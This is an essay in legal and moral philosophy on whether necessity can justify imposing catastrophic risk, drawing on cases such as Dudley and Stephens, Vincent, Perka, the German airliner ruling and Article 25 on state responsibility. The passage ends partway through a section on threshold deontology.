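# Can necessity, or the need to preserve moral life itself, justify imposing catastrophic risk on others?

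## The question, and the distinctions it rests on

To claim necessity is to claim that an otherwise wrongful act was the only way to avert something worse. Sailors have made this claim after tying up at a stranger's dock in a storm. Governments make it when the stakes are far larger. States that keep nuclear weapons, for instance, have long defended the danger to everyone else by citing the war or conquest they expect if they disarm. Some defenders argue that, beyond the deaths, a whole community would be destroyed, along with the conditions in which people can live as moral agents at all. They conclude that a moral rule against saving the community would defeat its own purpose.

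At its simplest, the question is whether one party may expose everyone to a small chance of ruin because it believes that holding back would be worse. The party could be a state, a company or a single person. It decides alone, and the others, who bear most of the danger, have not agreed to it.

Those who answer yes usually rely on an argument in four steps, though they seldom set it out so baldly:

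Step 1: A grave evil threatens.

Step 2: Only the risky act will avert it.

Step 3: That evil is worse than the risk which the act imposes.

Step 4: Therefore the act is permitted, or at least excused.

Step 1 is a claim of fact, usually a forecast. It does not specify how near the evil is or who caused it, so the party may have helped create the emergency it now invokes. Step 2 depends on the word "only". It fails if a slower or safer course would have worked just as well, however terrible the evil.

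Step 3 compares an evil with a risk, but the evil is uncertain too. A party might put the chance of the evil at 10% if it holds back and at 4% if it acts, since few acts are certain to avert anything. Acting then lowers the chance by six percentage points, not ten. Let E be the badness of the evil and R the badness of the ruin. Let q₀ and q₁ be the chance of the evil without the act and with it, and p the chance that the act brings ruin. On one natural reading, step 3 requires (q₀ − q₁)E to be greater than pR. Whether expected harm is the right measure for a danger that people have not accepted is a separate, disputed question.

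Step 4 does not follow from the other three alone. It also requires a principle about when averting something worse makes a wrongful act permissible, and someone can reject that principle while accepting every earlier step. Step 4 also contains two conclusions of quite different strength, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

### Justification and excuse

Someone who offers a justification argues that the act was permissible in the circumstances, while someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but argues that the agent deserves less blame or none. Criminal lawyers have worked out this distinction in the most detail. *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on the theory of criminal law, places it within a series of three questions. The first is whether the act broke a valid prohibition. If it did, the second is whether the act was justified and therefore lawful.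 If it was not, the third is whether the agent is personally answerable. Killing a fly breaks no such prohibition, so the inquiry ends at the first question. Killing an attacker in self-defence does break one, because the attacker is a human being, but the act is justified and the inquiry ends at the second question. An insane attacker's assault is not justified, so the inquiry continues to the third question, where his condition excuses him.

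In English law, the difference once determined whether a man who killed kept his property. One who killed in a sudden brawl, after retreating as far as he could, escaped execution but forfeited his property, while one who killed an aggressor and could invoke a statute of 1532 went free and kept his.

A small case shows what else depends on the distinction. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) imagines a backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the high mountains. She finds a cabin locked and boarded up for the winter, smashes a window, and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is plainly justified, and few readers will disagree. A second intruder, who breaks in on a clear day under the insane delusion that a storm is killing him, has at best an excuse.

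If the backpacker's entry is justified, an owner who is at home may not drive her back into the snow. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Vermont's *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908). Ploof alleged that in November 1904 a sudden storm caught him, his wife and their two children in a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain, that he tied up at Putnam's dock, and that Putnam's servant cast the boat off, after which the storm wrecked it and injured the family. The court assumed these allegations were true and held that necessity can justify entering another person's property, so Ploof could sue Putnam for turning him away. A jury later found for Ploof, and the same court upheld the verdict in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910). The owner is in a better position against the deluded intruder, because Western legal systems generally allow defensive force against an excused attack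 and forbid it against a justified one. For the same reason, a person under lawful arrest may not fight off the police officer.

The same difference applies to people who help them. A friend who hands the backpacker a crowbar assists in a lawful act, but a friend who hands one to the deluded man, knowing there is no storm, assists in a wrongful act and may have to answer for it, because the delusion excuses only the man who has it.

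Whether someone owes compensation distinguishes the two less clearly. The deluded man may well owe the owner for the window, but Feinberg argues that the backpacker does too, though she did nothing wrong. He uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means doing so wrongly. The backpacker infringed the owner's right without violating it. Her debt is evidence that he still had that right during the blizzard, since without it she might owe him sympathy, but hardly compensation.

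The Minnesota Supreme Court (1910) had reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* A steamship's crew kept her tied to a dock in Duluth through a storm, replacing the ropes as they broke, and she did $500 of damage to the dock. The crew had acted prudently, but the shipowner still had to pay. The law professor Christie (2006) objects in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* that the storm threatened only property, so the decision cannot support Feinberg's conclusion about saving a life. He thinks a person who destroys property to save human life owes nothing. An old English case that the Vermont judges recounted supports his view. When a tempest threatened a barge with forty-seven passengers, one of them threw another's casket overboard. The court ruled that each must bear his own loss unless the ferryman had overloaded the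 barge, in which case the ferryman was liable.

The party in the opening question acts on a belief that may be false. The same problem arises in criminal law when someone kills an innocent person whom he reasonably mistook for an attacker. The common law and American statutes treat him like anyone else who acts in self-defence. West German law did not, and *Justification* agrees with the West German approach, arguing that even a reasonable belief can only excuse, because it cannot by itself give a person the right to injure somebody innocent. If that is correct, a state that imposes a grave risk to forestall an attack nobody was planning has at most an excuse. Facts that could justify an act are also not enough if the person does not act on them. A patient who punches his doctor over the bill, unaware that the doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins, has no justification,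 because he was not responding to that threat.

A justification also differs from an excuse in that a party can weigh it before acting, as a reason to act. An excuse applies afterwards, when other people decide how much to blame someone who had no real choice or was out of his mind. Nobody can sensibly decide to impose a risk on the ground that he will have an excuse for it. A policy therefore needs a justification, even if some of those who carry it out may later have an excuse.

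### Necessity, self-defence and duress

These three pleas differ in where the threat comes from and who is harmed. In ordinary speech, people treat them as one because in each the agent says he had to do it.

Self-defence harms the attacker, whereas acting from necessity usually harms somebody who had no part in the threat, such as the owner of a cabin or a dock. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* defines duress as arising when another person threatens the agent with death or other serious harm unless he commits a specific crime. The victim of that crime is also usually an innocent third party.

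In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Ryan* (2013), the defence available to the accused depended on why she had been threatened. Nicole Ryan's husband was violent and controlling, and had threatened to kill her and their daughter. She agreed to pay $25,000 to a hit man, who turned out to be an undercover police officer. The trial judge accepted that she had acted from intense and reasonable fear and acquitted her on the ground of duress. The Supreme Court held that duress was not open to her because her husband had not made the threats to force her to commit the offence. An accused person in that position can rely only on self-defence. The Court described duress and necessity as excuses for acts that remain wrong, and self-defence as a justification, because the victim is also the attacker and brought the harm on himself. Although it rejected the duress defence, the Court stayed the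 proceedings, so Ryan did not face a second trial.

The point about the purpose of the threat also applies to states. A government that says its rival "forces" it to take some terrible risk is rarely under duress in this sense, because the rival has usually become dangerous without ordering it to do anything. The government can plead self-defence for a countermeasure that endangers the rival's attacking forces, but if fallout from the same act drifts over neutral countries, it also needs a different kind of defence for endangering them.

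Lawyers disagree about whether necessity justifies an act or merely excuses it. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), Canadian judges treated it as an excuse for wrongful conduct that the agent could not realistically avoid. *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of that decision, disputes that necessity can only ever be an excuse. *Justification* uses the separate name "lesser evils" for the version that rests on costs and benefits, as when someone takes a neighbour's car without asking because it is the fastest way to get a sick child to hospital. According to the textbook chapter *Justification versus Excuse*, the drafters of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, doubted that they could draw sensible lines between the two kinds of defence and thought the added complexity not worthwhile. Their concern was with writing a usable statute, and whether an act was right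 or merely forgivable still matters greatly to the moral question.

### Harm, risk and the people exposed

The neighbour's car also illustrates the difference between harming someone and imposing a risk on them. Losing the use of his car for an afternoon is a small but certain harm to the neighbour. If the driver then speeds through the town, he exposes every pedestrian on the route to a chance of injury. He imposes this risk on them, since they have not consented to it, but he most probably harms none of them. Whether they have any complaint if they all get home safely is a difficult question in the ethics of risk. The cabin, dock and barge cases give little help with it, because in each of them everyone knows whose property is damaged and how much.

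The driver does not intend to hit anyone, either, though he foresees that he might. An agent intends a harm when he aims at it, as an end or as a means, and merely foresees it when he expects it as a by-product that does not serve his plan. The outcome alone does not show whether a harm was intended. The philosopher Kamm observes that in voluntary euthanasia both the patient and the doctor intend the death, while in physician-assisted suicide the patient intends it and the doctor may or may not. Many moralists hold that intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm. Most people who impose catastrophic risks merely foresee the harm, since they hope it never happens, but someone who threatens catastrophe to frighten an enemy uses the danger itself as a means.

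Whether harm is justified also depends on who suffers it. A person is liable to harm when something he has done removes or weakens his claim against it, so that whoever inflicts it does him no wrong. Nearly all Western legal systems permit deadly force to prevent rape, and some permit it in certain cases to protect property. Liability can explain this feature of self-defence, but simply weighing the interests at stake cannot, since a life would ordinarily count for more than property. *Justification* accounts for it by discounting the aggressor's interests in proportion to his wrongdoing, because he has partly forfeited them. Forfeiting a right through one's own fault differs from waiving it by consenting.

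Feinberg takes up an example of Thomson's in which a liable person and an innocent one are in the same line of fire. A malevolent aggressor has tied a child to the front of a tank and drives it at someone who has nowhere to hide. The intended victim fires an antitank gun, killing both. Feinberg presumes that self-defence justifies the shot. The shooter owes the aggressor's heirs nothing, but she has infringed the child's right to life and owes the child's parents whatever amends she can make. The child's death is foreseen but not intended, since the shot would have worked as well without the child there. It is not obvious that the rule against resisting justified force extends this far. The backpacker's host has to put up with a broken window, but it is much harder to believe that the child would have to allow the shot if she could stop it.

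Like the child, nearly everyone endangered by a catastrophic risk has neither threatened anyone nor consented to the danger. A risk is catastrophic when the possible harm is so widespread and lasting that its victims could be neither compensated nor restored, with human extinction as the limiting case. The backpacker can find the owner in spring and pay for the window, and the shooter can at least go to the parents. After a large enough disaster, there may be no one able to make amends, and extinction would also leave no one to receive them.

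The word "catastrophic" describes the size of the harm, not its probability, so a catastrophic risk may be very unlikely. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. That figure is an average and would never be the actual death toll, since almost certainly nobody would die, and otherwise everyone would.

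## Necessity as a defence in law

Judges worked out the limits of necessity in cases involving a lifeboat, a stranded smuggling ship, a hijacked airliner and a dam. These disasters were all much smaller than 800,000 expected deaths, for which no court has tried anyone. In each case, someone argued that breaking a rule was the only way to stop something terrible that was about to happen. Judges sometimes refused the defence even when they accepted that the danger was real.

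### Killing to survive

In July 1884 a storm wrecked an English yacht 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The crew of four escaped in an open boat with two one-pound tins of turnips and no water. They were Thomas Dudley, the captain; Edwin Stephens; a man named Brooks; and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen. They caught a turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. By the eighteenth day they had gone seven days without food and five without water, and Dudley and Stephens suggested that one of them should die to feed the rest. Brooks refused, and refused again when Dudley proposed drawing lots, and nobody asked Parker. On the twentieth day, as the boy lay helpless in the bottom of the boat, Dudley killed him with a knife. The three men fed on his body for four days, until a passing ship picked them up.

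The jury set out the facts and left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. Most of its findings favoured the accused. It found that the men would probably have died before the ship came if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker was weaker and would probably have died first. No sail was in sight, and there was no reasonable prospect of rescue. But the jury also found that, if anyone had to die, there was no greater need to kill Parker than any of the others. In the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), five judges held unanimously that the killing was murder.

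Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, argued that when earlier English lawyers wrote of killing from necessity, they meant self-defence. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale had written that a man ought to die rather than obey an attacker who threatens to kill him unless he kills a bystander. Hale had also denied that starvation excused stealing food, so he could hardly have thought it excused murder. Only Francis Bacon gave the defence much support. He thought a drowning man could justifiably push another off a floating plank to save himself, but Coleridge replied that English law had no such general rule.

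Coleridge also argued, without relying on old books, that people sometimes have a duty to give up their lives, as a captain may have for his crew, so the wish to survive cannot settle what someone may do. He then asked who should judge such necessity, and whether the value of a life should be measured by strength, intellect or something else. The proposed defence would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it, as when Dudley chose to kill the youngest and weakest person in the boat.

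One of Coleridge's arguments is poor. He said the killing would have been useless whether a ship came the next day or never came, but this ignores the possibility of a ship arriving four days later, which is what happened. His point about who decides is much stronger, because it applies even if the killing was the only way to survive. It also seems to apply to a government that endangers others to save itself, though the judges expressly set aside the case of war.

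The Queen's Bench Division sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge had admitted that judges must often set standards they could not meet themselves. The court therefore left compassion to the sovereign and refused to make it a defence.

Immanuel Kant had reached a different conclusion about punishment in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He argued that a court should not punish a shipwrecked man who shoves another off a plank to save himself. No penal law could deter this man, Kant reasoned, because the worst a court can threaten is death at some later date, and he is certain to drown now if he does nothing. But Kant held that the man had no right to push someone who had done him no harm, and that no necessity could make the wrong lawful. He called the act unpunishable rather than blameless, and complained that jurists confused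 the two.

Bacon, Kant and Coleridge thus disagree about much the same act. Bacon considers it justified, Kant wrong but not punishable, and Coleridge murder. Kant's argument about punishment covers only people in immediate danger of death. A minister who approves a dangerous policy is not in such danger, and the prospect of a trial might well change his mind. Kant's denial that necessity creates a right, however, applies to everyone, including the minister.

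English judges have since authorised a killing partly on the ground of necessity. In *Re A* (2000), doctors asked the Court of Appeal whether they could separate conjoined twins. The weaker girl's heart and lungs could not sustain her, and she would die during the operation. Without it, both girls would die within months. The court allowed the surgery. Lord Justice Brooke thought that Coleridge's worry about choosing a victim did not arise, because the weaker girl's own condition had already marked her out for an early death. Judges also made the decision beforehand, after hearing argument on behalf of both children, so it was not left to the people who stood to gain.

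*Necessity and Death*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, argues that necessity should never cover intentional killing. It prefers the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Latimer* (2001), which refused the defence to a father who had killed his severely disabled daughter to end her pain. But even if *Re A* was right, it would be hard to extend to a catastrophic risk, because most of the people endangered would have lived long lives without the risky act.

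### Excuse in Canada, choice of evils in the United States

Much of the modern argument centres on a Canadian case, *Perka v The Queen*. The accused were shipping marijuana from Colombia towards Alaska when their vessel had mechanical trouble in bad weather. They headed for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared that the ship would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the men with importing the drug and possessing it for trafficking. The defendants replied that they had never planned to bring it into Canada.

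Justice Dickson, writing for the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada, gave the example of a lost mountaineer who breaks into a cabin when he is about to freeze to death. The mountaineer could physically refrain, but his act is "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". Feinberg thinks the mountaineer does nothing wrong, whereas Dickson thinks he does wrong but that punishing him would be unjust. Dickson was reluctant to call the act justified because judges would then have to decide whether breaking a statute had served society better than obeying it, which he thought was the legislature's job.

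His limits on the defence follow from this. The peril must be clear and imminent, there must be no reasonable and lawful way out, and the harm done must be less than the harm avoided. The fact that the men were already smuggling did not in itself rule out the defence, but they would have had difficulty if a reasonable observer could have foreseen that the voyage would lead to such an emergency. The Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not properly asked the jury to consider whether the men had a lawful alternative. Justice Wilson agreed with the result, but she would have accepted that necessity could be a justification where the accused was carrying out a conflicting legal duty.

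This kind of excuse is little help to a government or company that imposes a risk after long deliberation. Unlike a freezing man who breaks a lock, it has compared several options and chosen the one it thinks best, so it needs a rule that permits the lesser evil.

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, published by the American Law Institute in 1962, sets out a necessity defence. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) lists its three requirements. The actor must believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid harm to himself or someone else. The harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the law he breaks exists to prevent. And the legislature must not have plainly ruled the justification out. The actor's belief is enough only for the first requirement. A judge or jury decides which harm was greater, so a man who sincerely thinks that his yacht is worth more than a stranger's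 life cannot rely on that belief to justify his conduct.

Carelessness limits the defence but does not remove it. Suppose a camper negligently starts a forest fire and then burns a neighbour's field to stop it spreading. He may still have a defence to a charge of deliberately burning the field. But if someone dies there, he cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only negligence. The same applies if he did not start the fire but was negligent in thinking that he had to burn the field.

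The section does not exclude killing. The drafters' commentary accepts that someone might justifiably flood a farm and drown the people on it to save a town. Such cases raise separate problems about moving a harm from one group to another. The section also does not require the danger to be "imminent", a word Hawaii's legislators added when they enacted their version, *Choice of evils*, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes.

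Most American legislatures have been even more cautious. In *Codifying Necessity*, Hoffheimer finds that the federal government and a majority of states have refused to enact a general necessity defence, and that the states with a statute restrict it heavily. He concludes that the Model Penal Code's version, section 3.02, has much more influence in universities than in law. Section 3.02 is therefore poor evidence that Americans have generally agreed to let people break the law whenever doing so prevents more harm than it causes.

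Federal courts have considered necessity as part of the common law, even without a statute. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991) arose from a December 1989 protest against American involvement in El Salvador. Thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, splashed simulated blood on the walls and carpets, and refused to leave. Three of them appealed against their convictions, arguing that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed. The trial judge had accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian.

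To plead necessity, they needed some evidence on each of four points:

1. They faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser.
2. They acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. They reasonably expected their conduct to avert that harm directly.
4. They had no lawful alternative.

The Ninth Circuit could have rejected the appeal on the evidence, but it went further and held that the defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break one law to object to another law or policy. The majority reasoned that a policy properly adopted by elected representatives is not a harm in the legal sense. It added that splashing a tax office would not stop a killing in El Salvador unless Congress changed its mind, and that petitioning Congress always counts as a lawful alternative, even if the petition has no realistic chance of success.

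This last step is hard to reconcile with the court's view that a prisoner in a burning jail need not stay in his cell on the chance that somebody will rescue him. A protester may be just as sure that Congress will do nothing. The rule makes more sense as a rule about authority. According to the majority, necessity lets a person act as a legislature would and make an exception to the law, subject to later review by a court. If the legislature has already considered the matter and chosen otherwise, the individual has no such exception to make.

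The requirement of a direct effect also bears on larger dangers. A state that takes a risk to make its rival back down depends on the rival's decision, just as the protesters depended on Congress. If the risk is catastrophic, there may be no court left to review the state's decision afterwards. Judge Fernandez agreed that the protesters should lose, but doubted that necessity rests on social benefit alone. He asked what benefit there was in letting a condemned mass murderer escape from a prison fire.

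### German law and the hijacked airliner

German legislators have enacted both an excuse like Dickson's and a defence like the American choice of evils. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the Criminal Code, section 34 makes an act lawful if it averts a present danger that nothing else could avert and the interest it protects *substantially* outweighs the interest it harms. The act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger. Feinberg's backpacker would easily meet these conditions, since her life matters far more than a window.

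Under section 35, a person whose act remains unlawful still "acts without guilt" if he was averting a present danger to the life, limb or liberty of himself, a relative or someone close to him. He need not save more than he destroys. But he is not excused if he could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because he caused it or had a special legal duty to face it. Dudley and Stephens would have had a much better chance under this section than they had in England, though prosecutors might have argued that a captain must accept more danger than his crew. Someone who kills one stranger to save five others cannot use section 35. On the usual German view, section 34 does not justify his act either, because lives have equal value and five cannot be added together to outweigh one.

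The German parliament tried to make an exception to this after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a small aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Under the Aviation Security Act of 2005, the defence minister could order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if it was going to be used to kill people and force was the only means of averting the present danger. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft. Parliament wrote most of the ordinary conditions of necessity into the statute.

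Six frequent air travellers challenged the provision, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief, and that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board violates their right to life and their human dignity. The judges reasoned that the hijackers have already deprived these people of control over their lives, and that the state would then treat them as objects in an operation to save others.

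Defenders of the statute argued that anyone who boards an aircraft accepts this danger, which the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed as a fiction. They also argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon, but the court said this denied that the passengers were human beings. Their last argument was that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court answered that a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that people on the ground usually could not be sure how long the passengers had left.

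An association of pilots told the court that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, so officials often have to guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation on board might change within seconds while the minister relied on poor communications. The judges thought that if only the attackers are on board, they are responsible for this uncertainty, because they can show that they are harmless by turning away or landing. Shooting at them would therefore not violate their dignity. Passengers, however, can do nothing to correct the minister's mistake. Most people exposed to a catastrophic risk are in the passengers' position, because the party imposing the risk may have misjudged the threat and they cannot prove it in time.

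The judges' claim that the passengers would die *as a means* of saving others is less clearly correct. Their deaths would contribute nothing to the rescue, which would work just as well if the hijackers were alone on the plane. In this respect they resemble the child tied to the front of the tank, whose death Feinberg's shooter foresees but does not intend. The ruling's stronger claim may be that a legislature cannot decide in advance to withdraw the state's protection from some innocent people in order to protect others.

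The judges did not decide whether a pilot who shot down an airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime. Because a hijacking does not threaten a state with collapse, they also left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives if that were the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. Many defenders of imposing catastrophic risk have this second situation in mind.

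### Why a justified person may still have to pay

A person whose act is justified under criminal law may still have to pay for the damage it causes. The Model Penal Code expressly preserves any civil claim for damages, and in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the case of the steamship tied to the dock, the Minnesota Supreme Court explained why the dock's owner could recover damages even though the crew had acted properly.

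The majority relied on the fact that the crew had chosen to save the more valuable ship by renewing the ropes and letting it damage somebody else's dock. If the ropes had broken and the storm had thrown the ship against another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing, because nobody would have chosen that damage. The judges compared the crew's choice to taking a valuable cable that happened to lie nearby and using it to secure the ship. Everyone would expect the shipowner to pay for the cable, however sensible it was to take it.

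A person may be allowed to use another's property in an emergency, but it still belongs to its owner. The dock owner has to tolerate the damage, but compensation means he does not also have to pay for the rescue. Two judges dissented, partly because they thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners accepts the risk of storms. The majority also remarked that a starving man who takes food should pay for it when he can. This remark counts against Christie's view that a person who destroys property to save a life owes nothing, but only weakly, because the case did not involve a starving man.

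The duty to pay also gives a captain who knows that his employer must pay for the dock a reason to ask whether saving the ship is worth it. With a catastrophic risk, this check mostly disappears, because the party that takes the risk keeps the benefit if nothing goes wrong and could never pay for the damage if something did. The principle in *Vincent* therefore cannot simply be extended to permit every danger whose creator promises to pay for the damage.

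### States

A state that endangers its neighbours shares no legislature with them, and often no court can compel it to appear. International lawyers have nevertheless developed a strict version of the necessity plea. The main text is the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 25, a state may not invoke necessity to excuse itself from an international obligation unless it meets the following conditions.

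Under paragraph 1(a), a state can plead necessity only if it had no other means of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A serious inconvenience is not enough, and neither is a danger that might develop. The International Law Commission's commentaries on the articles (2001) exclude the plea if any other lawful course was available, even a more expensive one. They allow for some uncertainty about the future, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

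Paragraph 1(b) requires that the act not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. This looks like an absolute limit, under which a state could not ruin a neighbour even to save itself from something worse. The commentaries interpret it more like a comparison, in which the interest protected must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment, not just in the acting state's opinion. On either reading, a state that puts human survival at risk would struggle to meet this condition, since survival is plainly an essential interest of the whole community. The text leaves open whether a small chance of destroying an interest already "seriously impairs" it.

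Under paragraph 2(a), a state cannot invoke necessity if the obligation itself excludes it. For example, some rules of the law of war already take military need into account, so a state cannot plead the same need to escape them.

Under paragraph 2(b), necessity is also unavailable if the state contributed to the situation. According to the commentaries, the contribution must be substantial and not merely incidental. Why an agent's earlier fault should count against it is a separate problem.

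Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide. Article 27 requires a state to resume compliance once the necessity has passed, and leaves open whether it owes compensation.

The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 illustrates what might qualify. The Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil. After other methods had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The peril was visible from the coast, and the bombs mainly damaged a ship that was already lost.

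The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied an earlier draft of these rules in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In May 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros, on its own territory, and it later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It feared, among other things, that the dam would damage the wells that supplied much of Budapest's drinking water.

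The Court accepted that the natural environment could be an essential interest, but rejected Hungary's plea. The feared damage was uncertain and mostly long-term, and merely fearing a possible peril was not enough. A distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable, but Hungary had not shown that it was. Hungary also had other remedies, such as depositing gravel in the river below the dam to protect the riverbed. It had also helped to create the situation, having signed an agreement to speed up the project three months before it stopped work.

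Most importantly for the general question, the judges held that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions of necessity are met. This applies Coleridge's objection to governments. Hungary could decide what to do in 1989, but its decision did not settle whether it had acted lawfully. Hungary also conceded that necessity would not have freed it from its duty to compensate its partner.

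The same court was less definite when the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, it concluded that this would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not say definitively whether it would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when the very survival of a state was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided the outcome with his casting vote. Three of the judges voted against the conclusion because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

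The opinion offers only weak support for a legal right to risk catastrophe for national survival. The judges found no such right, and Bedjaoui wrote separately that their inability to say more should not be taken to leave open the possibility of one. They were also discussing self-defence, which has its own rules, and not the plea in Article 25. They were, however, unwilling to settle the question. The German judges later made a similar reservation about attacks on the existence of the state. In both cases the law becomes uncertain when the survival of a whole political community is in danger. Whether morality allows a state even to threaten such a catastrophe is a separate question.

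### The recurring conditions

The table below compares the conditions across these sources. Some conditions determine whether an act is lawful, and others only whether to excuse the person who did it.

| Condition | Who requires it | Where it is weaker or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril | *Perka v The Queen*; the Ninth Circuit; sections 34 and 35 of the German code ("present danger"); Article 25; *Gabčíkovo* | The Model Penal Code does not mention imminence, though the Hawaii Revised Statutes do |
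| No alternative | *Perka v The Queen*; the Model Penal Code; the Ninth Circuit; sections 34 and 35; Article 25; *Gabčíkovo* | Under the Model Penal Code, the actor's belief is enough unless he formed it recklessly or negligently |
| Likely success | The Ninth Circuit (a direct effect that the accused reasonably expected); section 34 (an adequate means) | Elsewhere it is mostly implicit in the idea that the act was necessary to avert the harm |
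| Proportion | *Perka v The Queen*; the Model Penal Code; the Ninth Circuit; section 34 (a substantial margin); Article 25, as its commentaries interpret it | Section 35 contains no explicit weighing of interests |
| No prior fault | Article 25; *Gabčíkovo*; section 35, if the person could be expected to accept a danger he caused | The Model Penal Code removes the defence only for crimes of recklessness or negligence; *Perka* counts only emergencies that were clearly foreseeable |
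| Limits on whom one may harm | *Dudley and Stephens* and Kant (no right to kill an innocent person to save oneself); the Federal Constitutional Court (innocent people on board); Article 25 (other states and the international community) | The Model Penal Code sets no such limit in its text; *Re A* allowed a killing where the victim could not have survived for long |

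## When averting a greater harm may override a right

The Model Penal Code allows that someone might justifiably flood a farm and drown the people on it to save a town, whereas German lawyers usually deny that five lives can outweigh one. The people on the farm have done nothing to lose their right not to be drowned, so anyone who floods their land has to explain why he may override it.

A lesser-evil justification is an attempt at such an explanation. Written out in full, it has four premises:

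1. Unless the agent acts, some people will suffer a grave harm.
2. The only way to prevent this is an act that harms other people, who are not liable to be harmed.
3. The harm prevented is much greater than the harm done.
4. People's rights against harm give way when respecting them would allow a much greater harm.

Conclusion: the agent may act, although he infringes the rights of the people he harms.

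Premise 3 is easy to apply when all the harms are deaths, and harder when someone has to weigh one death against a million headaches. Philosophers disagree most about premise 4.

### Three answers

Consequentialists, who judge an act by its outcome, accept premise 4 but would drop the word "much", because they think the agent should choose the smaller total harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a case that critics often use against them. A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save them all. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist must say the surgeon should kill the healthy patient.

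Consequentialists can reply that each of the five loses as much by dying as the healthy patient would, and that the surgeon's refusal to kill is no comfort to them. If killing is so terrible, it seems perverse to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Even people who condemn a man for killing one person to stop five murders would hope that the five survive. But they can hope that a wrongful act does some good without approving of it, so their hope shows only that the five deaths matter.

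Many consequentialists also want surgeons to obey a firm rule against killing patients, because a hospital that let surgeons weigh one patient's life against others' would soon do more harm than good. A rule defended this way gives less protection in a one-time emergency, and people who plead necessity for imposing a catastrophic risk usually say they face such an emergency.

Absolutists reject premise 4. They hold that some acts, such as deliberately killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "let justice be done, though the world perish". Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a decent person would not even consider such an act as a way of averting disaster. John Finnis, a natural-law legal philosopher, argues that life is one of several basic goods that no common scale can measure, so nobody can show that killing one person produces a greater good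 overall.

The absolutist can also point out that nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the five loses one life, as the healthy patient would. A critic may object that if totals don't matter, there is no reason to rescue five strangers rather than one. But an absolutist can accept that the number of people matters in choosing whom to rescue, yet deny that it ever makes killing permissible.

This position is much harder to hold when a million people will die from a hidden nuclear device unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many philosophers think a morality must be wrong if it forbids the torture even then. Bernard Williams suggested that such horrors lie beyond morality, and that people facing them will just act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, with some justification, that this leaves people without guidance when they most need it.

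Many absolutists prohibit only *intended* killing, and allow good consequences to justify an act that risks or foreseeably causes unintended deaths. An absolutist about murder can therefore approve of a policy that exposes a whole continent to a small chance of catastrophe.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore took a middle position in a 1989 article on torture. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore believes that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough lives are at stake. Moore called himself a threshold deontologist. His view fits what most people think about both the surgeon and the nuclear device, but it requires him to say how many lives are enough.

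### A simple model of the threshold

Suppose that harming someone counts *m* times as much as failing to prevent the same harm. An agent may then kill one person to save *n* others only if *n* is greater than *m*. For a consequentialist, *m* is 1, and for an absolutist, no finite *n* is large enough.

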